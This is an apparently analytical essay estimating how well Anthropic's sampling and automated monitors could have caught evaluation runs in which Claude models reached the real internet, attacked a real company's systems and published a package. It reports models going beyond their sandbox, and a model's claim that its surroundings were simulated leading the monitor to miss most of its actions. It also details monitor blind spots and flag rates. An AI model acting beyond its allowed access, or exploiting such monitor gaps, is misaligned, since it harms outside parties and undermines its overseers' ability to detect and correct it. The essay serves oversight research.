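The set consists of runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, so it isn't a random sample of Claude's work, or even of its evaluations. thezvi reasonably asks how the company can be sure it would notice misbehaviour when it overlooked these runs for so long. But thezvi also writes that Claude had open internet access in all 141,006 runs, while Anthropic claims only that Claude could have obtained it. If the internet was open in a tenth of the runs, the rate among those that could have gone wrong in this way was one in 2,350.

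The office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs cover, and complained that the company had not fully answered. Without those details, outsiders can't work out how the rate differed between models or changed over time.

The bad runs were not independent either. Four came from the same challenge, whose fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. If we treat the three incidents as independent, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. All three also came from environments built by one outside firm, Irregular, with a misconfiguration that left internet access open. A different firm's evaluations might have produced no incidents, or many more.

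### If Anthropic had sampled whole runs

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews only on "a sample of transcripts after the fact". Anthropic does not give the sample's size.

The nearest published figure is the 0.2% rate for miscellaneous internal traffic with signs of tool use. rud.is places the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in that traffic, but does not make clear which incidents they are. The main incident it describes happened in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, not in Anthropic's own evaluations. Anthropic also said in April that its offline monitoring left out most evaluations. So the rate for these runs may have been below 0.2%, and for some it may have been zero.

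If Anthropic had drawn 0.2% of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have read about 282. The chance of drawing at least one of the six bad runs would have been 1 − 0.998^6, or 1.2%. The table gives the odds at other levels of coverage, on the assumption that the reviewer recognises every bad run she reads:

| Coverage | Runs read | Chance of at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
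|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 282 | 1.2% | about 0 |
| 5% | 7,050 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 25% | 35,250 | 82% | 4% |
| 39.3% | 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 50% | 70,500 | 98% | 23% |
| 97.5% | 137,400 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Reading about 39% of the runs would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three incidents. A 95% chance of finding all three required reading 97.5%, because two of them consisted of a single run each. A sample containing a fraction *f* of the runs includes both of those runs with probability *f* × *f*, which reaches 0.95 when *f* is about 0.975. The incident with four runs hardly affects the result, since a sample that large is almost certain to include at least one of the four.

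Waiting for more incidents would not have helped much. Anthropic later discovered one more bad run, which brought the total to seven between January and July, or roughly one a month. A reviewer who reads 0.2% of runs finds one bad run in 500 on average, so at one bad run a month, her first find would take about 40 years.

A small sample could have caught the open internet connection, which probably affected many more runs than the six that ended badly. Suppose 1% of the 141,006 runs, or about 1,410, contained visible signs of it, such as a reply from a public website. A sample of 282 runs would then have had a 94% chance of including at least one. The 1% is an assumption, and a reviewer would have had to recognize such a reply as a warning. But Anthropic's later checks make it plausible that faults like this are more common than break-ins. In August, the company searched recent internal evaluations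 and found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the test environment.

Before the first run, an auditor can test whether the environment is sealed, which requires no sample. Anthropic concedes that careful validation of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

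### If it had sampled single exchanges

The odds change if the unit of review is smaller than a run. According to the description of the August Risk Report that thezvi quotes, the 0.2% rate applies to internal API traffic, which the monitor processes as prompts and completions. Sampled that way, each exchange between the agent's software and the model would have had its own one-in-500 chance of selection. Anthropic's remark about "a sample of transcripts" suggests that it sampled evaluations as whole runs, but neither description establishes which unit applied to these six.

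A 0.2% sample has a 1 − 0.998^500, or 63%, chance of including at least one call from a run of 500. The actual runs were longer. Anthropic later analysed one run from each incident in detail, and these contained roughly 1,300 to 2,100 actions each. If each action was one exchange, the monitor's sample would have had a 93% to 98% chance of including at least one exchange from each of these runs. On that assumption, a 0.2% sample almost certainly included exchanges from several of the bad runs.

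The monitor might still have sampled the wrong part of the run. In the analysed run from the largest incident, the model took about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target, then about 150 inside the real company's systems. The chance of drawing at least one of those 150 is 26%. The monitor might also detect them from a later exchange, because later prompts repeat what happened before, although the software shortens the history to a summary when it grows too long.

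The larger difficulty was recognizing the failures. Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the three transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged about half of the actions in Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the real company, but only about 1% in the run where Claude Mythos 5 published the PyPI package. In that run, the model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

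One percent of the run's 1,881 actions is about 19. A 0.2% sample had a 98% chance of including at least one action from the run, but under a 4% chance of including any of the 19 that would have been flagged. Reading every exchange would have produced all 19 flags, but that might not have helped. In April the monitor was also flagging about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, so nothing would have distinguished this run for the researchers who review about fifty a week.

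When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only messages, tool calls and their results, the flag rate for the Mythos 5 run rose to about 50%. At that rate, a 0.2% sample would have had an 85% chance of containing at least one flag. But removing the reasoning would have lowered the flag rate in the third incident, which involved an internal research model. The monitor flagged that run because the model's reasoning described the harm, and the tool calls and results alone did not raise flags. A company could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review whatever either version flags, at about twice the cost.

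People made a similar mistake at first. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

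A more sensitive monitor may not solve the problem, because a cybersecurity evaluation looks like an attack even when it runs as intended. The classifiers that block hacking requests in Anthropic's public models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts, and many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cyber evaluations because they flag so much. They would have detected the six bad runs, but presumably would also have flagged many of the other 141,000.

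The July search succeeded because it looked for evidence that Claude had got onto the internet. Checking whether a run contains a connection to an outside system depends much less on how a reader interprets the model's motives, so the search could find six such runs within a day among thousands of simulated attacks.

### What the first search left out

The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says it relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missed set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

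Reviewers missed this run because it was never on the list of runs to read. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame, and every calculation in the table above assumes that it contains all the bad runs. A run outside the frame has no chance of being detected, even at 100% coverage. The first search therefore found only six of the seven bad runs now known, and three of the four incidents, although Anthropic had reviewed the whole list.

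After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, and many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and logs of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

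The first scan made the search far more efficient than random reading. A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have had only a 13% chance of containing at least one of the seven bad runs. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 167 million transcripts.

It also made the search affordable. If the transcripts averaged 200,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read 9.2 million of them for about $940,000 at the list prices used earlier, compared with $49 million for all 481 million. The original 141,006 runs would hardly have needed a scan, because even Claude Opus 5.5 could read them all for about $116,000 if they averaged 200,000 tokens, or about $1.2 million if they were ten times as long, at the same price per token. A person who spent ten hours on each run would need about 700 working years. So cost is a poor reason for having reviewed only a sample of the evaluations, at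 least at today's prices.

Finding four known incidents again is only a small test of the search's sensitivity, however many transcripts it covered. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, so the result doesn't show with 95% confidence that the search catches even half. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search, and all four came from the same partner's evaluations.

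Suppose Claude read 300,000 transcripts, drawn at random from the 472 million that the first scan passed over, and found nothing. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate would be one in 100,000, which still allows for about 4,700 incidents. Claude would have to read more than 100 million transcripts at random to bring the limit below ten incidents. In practice, confidence in the unread transcripts has to come from knowing that an attack on an outside system nearly always leaves an address in the transcript.

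That argument covers only attacks on outside systems. An agent that deletes jobs on Anthropic's own computing cluster may never contact a public address, so this search would be unlikely to escalate its transcript. The phrase "no others of similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out milder cases.

### The contractor exchanges

Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations, which followed the eleven-month lapse in its biological classifiers, was another search prompted by a discovery. Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn in the 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. (A transcript can contain many exchanges, so this isn't the share of transcripts flagged.)

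Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of the flagged transcripts. Of the rest, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of a model, and 62 did not. The Next Web reports that staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

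Automatic reading reduced 133 million exchanges to 92 transcripts for people to read. If one exchange in ten thousand had been dangerous, there would have been 13,300 of them. A Sonnet with even modest sensitivity should then have flagged more than 1,197 transcripts, unless the dangerous exchanges were concentrated in a few long conversations. The low count is therefore some evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by a few careful people. A person who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions may never write a turn that looks harmful, and a reader who sees only the human side can't notice that the model's answers have become dangerous.

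The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest point. Anyone reading them expects requests for dangerous information, so a real attempt would look like part of the job. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Yet staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If all 30 were harmless, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 34 of the 378 were genuine misuse. Reading the other 348 at an hour each would have taken one person about two months, which seems a small amount of work for removing that uncertainty.

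Anthropic concluded from the episode that there were now more likely to be other problems of this kind that it didn't yet know about. The fourth evaluation incident came to light later the same month.

### Estimating what is still missing

METR has agreed to investigate the four evaluation incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic is giving it access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. If METR also searched for incidents without using Anthropic's list, the overlap between the two lists would provide an estimate of how many incidents both had missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

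Suppose METR found three incidents, two of them already among Anthropic's four. It would have found half of the incidents Anthropic knew about. If its three were also about half of all incidents, the total would be about six. The two lists together would contain five, so about one would still be missing. With numbers this small the estimate would be rough, and it would be too low if both searches tended to miss the same transcripts, as two searches for web addresses probably would.
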